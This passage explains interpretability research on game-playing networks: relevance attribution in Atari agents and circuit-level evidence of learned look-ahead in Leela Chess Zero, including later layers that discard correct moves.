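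A researcher can change an attention weight inside the network and see whether the output changes. A relevance share is not a quantity inside the network, so researchers can't patch it, and another attribution method may give a different share. The attention weight reflects only the QK side, while relevance is traced from the pixels to the output and combines the QK and OV sides. The two can therefore disagree in an agent with an attention layer. In the driving example, vehicle C could hold 99% of the attention without affecting the choice between braking and accelerating.

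Relevance can still lead to sound conclusions if experiments follow, and Beylier and colleagues ran them. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout and measured relevance on the same set of frames throughout training. At first, relevance shifted in all agents from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle. Later, it shifted back to the bricks in the two kinds of Q-network, DQN and QR-DQN. The bricks ended up with about 60% of the relevance in these agents, compared with about 20% in the policy-gradient agents, A2C and PPO.

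When the researchers then changed the colour of the bricks, the Q-networks lost nearly all of their reward, while the policy-gradient agents lost almost none. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels, affected none of the agents. The Q-networks' dependence on brick colour could therefore be predicted from the relevance shares, but not from the scores.

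The test does not show why the bricks matter to a Q-network. Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the stored past experience that Q-networks learn from. Another possible reason is that a Q-network predicts the total future reward, which depends on how many bricks are left. The bricks could then raise or lower all the action values together, and a strange colour might disturb the differences between those values as a side effect.

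In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, the agents still assigned some relevance to the useless ball. When they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the useless one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences.

### Chess squares as entities

A chessboard suits circuit analysis better than a screen because its 64 squares are natural entities and the position is fully known. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. They left out the tree search that the engine normally uses to try out sequences of moves, and asked whether the network considers future moves on its own.

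The network, Leela for short, is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 heads. Each square has its own embedding, and every square can attend to every other, so a head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights for each board position. The logit of a move is the dot product of two vectors, one computed from the square the piece leaves and the other from the square where it lands. Leela learned by predicting the moves that a search with an earlier network had favoured. Its training labels therefore contained the results of look-ahead, although its input is only the current board.

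Multiplying weights would explain only part of Leela's attention, because the network adds a second set of numbers to the query-key scores before the softmax. A separate feed-forward network computes these numbers from the entire board, and the QK circuit as defined for the driving network leaves them out. Jenner and colleagues therefore relied on patching, ablation and probes.

They started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move. They kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solves but a much weaker network does not, and in which the opponent's reply is easy to predict. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. Each turn by either player counts as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

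### The square of the third move

If Leela's choice of the knight move depends on the rook move that follows, the network should contain information about the rook move. Since the network's output layer computes each move from the squares involved, the researchers guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on those moves' squares. They replaced the network's internal values, one square and one layer at a time, with values from a nearly identical board on which the first move no longer works.

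In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle, chosen as a deliberately strict comparison, averaged only 0.55. In later layers, the important square was the one where the first move lands, as if the information had moved there.

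When the researchers patched attention heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 stood out. It seems to move information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, because its query on the first move's square often attends to the third move's square. Setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. Zeroing weights can leave a square with weights that no longer sum to 1, but this artefact can't explain the result, because zeroing the other 4,095 weights disturbs the head far more and still has less effect.

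Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the way a particular piece moves. The researchers found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They stopped the heads for the relevant piece from attending to the third move's landing square, which should hide what that piece could do from there. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or on a random square, had little effect.

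Finally, they trained a probe with the same form as a QK circuit. With h_y for the internal values on square y and t₁ for the first move's landing square, it predicts the third move's landing square t₃ as

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

After layer 12, the probe was right on 92% of the test puzzles. The same probe on a network with random weights was right on only 15%, so the probe did not solve the puzzles itself.

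All of this evidence concerns where the head attends and whether that attention matters. The information its OV circuit carries from one square to the other remains unknown. It could be "the rook gives mate here", or a much vaguer signal that something good happens on h4.

### Sacrifices, checkmates and longer lines

The selection of puzzles limits the finding. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the remaining 17%, Jenner and colleagues found weaker effects throughout, and the special attention weight in layer 12 had less effect than the head's other weights combined.

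Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and analysed each group separately. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most when the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 were more important, and when all three squares differ, no single head stood out. Head 12 in layer 12 was also much more important in puzzles that end in checkmate, while head 17 in the same layer was more important in longer puzzles that do not.

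This head carries information back from future moves only for certain geometrical patterns, and mostly when mate is near. Within those patterns, however, Cruz found that it also carries information from later moves. The fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most groups of longer puzzles. A probe could predict the seventh move's square better than chance, though not well.

Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line of play and left open whether Leela compares several. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as one would expect if Leela compares the two lines.

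Cruz concedes that these results do not distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that has seen many rook mates on the edge of the board might mark h4 as important without working out the moves in between. Patching a separate square for the second move, the opponent's reply, had no significant direct effect in any group, which weakly supports that reading. But a reply that is easy to predict may need no elaborate representation, and probes could read it from the network. Cruz suggests that future work use positions under slightly altered rules, which would be a good test because memorised patterns should fail there before planning does.

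### Right answers that later layers discard

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied what they call forgotten puzzles, in which some intermediate layer chooses the winning move but the final output does not. They found the move Leela would choose after each layer by setting the outputs of all later layers to zero. After filtering puzzles in nearly the same way as Jenner and colleagues, they had 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

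Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these positions and found look-ahead intact, which counts against the obvious explanation that it fails there. The third move's landing square was again unusually important. The probe reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, removing the special attention weight in layer 12 had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

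After its last attention layer, the network still solves 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but the feed-forward layer that follows changes the move. An analysis of attention heads alone, however accurate, would have mispredicted the network's move in these cases.

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. A separate output of the network estimates who will win, and in 97% of cases it rates the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. The training objective also favors the winning move. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training labels, that move received 93.1% of the weight on average.

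They suspect the cause is a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in ordinary games but wrong in these puzzles. To test this, they shifted Leela's internal values in layer 13 in a direction that makes it give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift led Leela to solve 519 it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved. The best shifts along this direction did much better than random ones.

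The explanation is plausible, but the shift does more than restore discarded answers. With it, Leela also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. The shift may simply make Leela play more boldly, which helps because puzzle solutions are so often sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one, and they do not describe how the final feed-forward layer produces the override.
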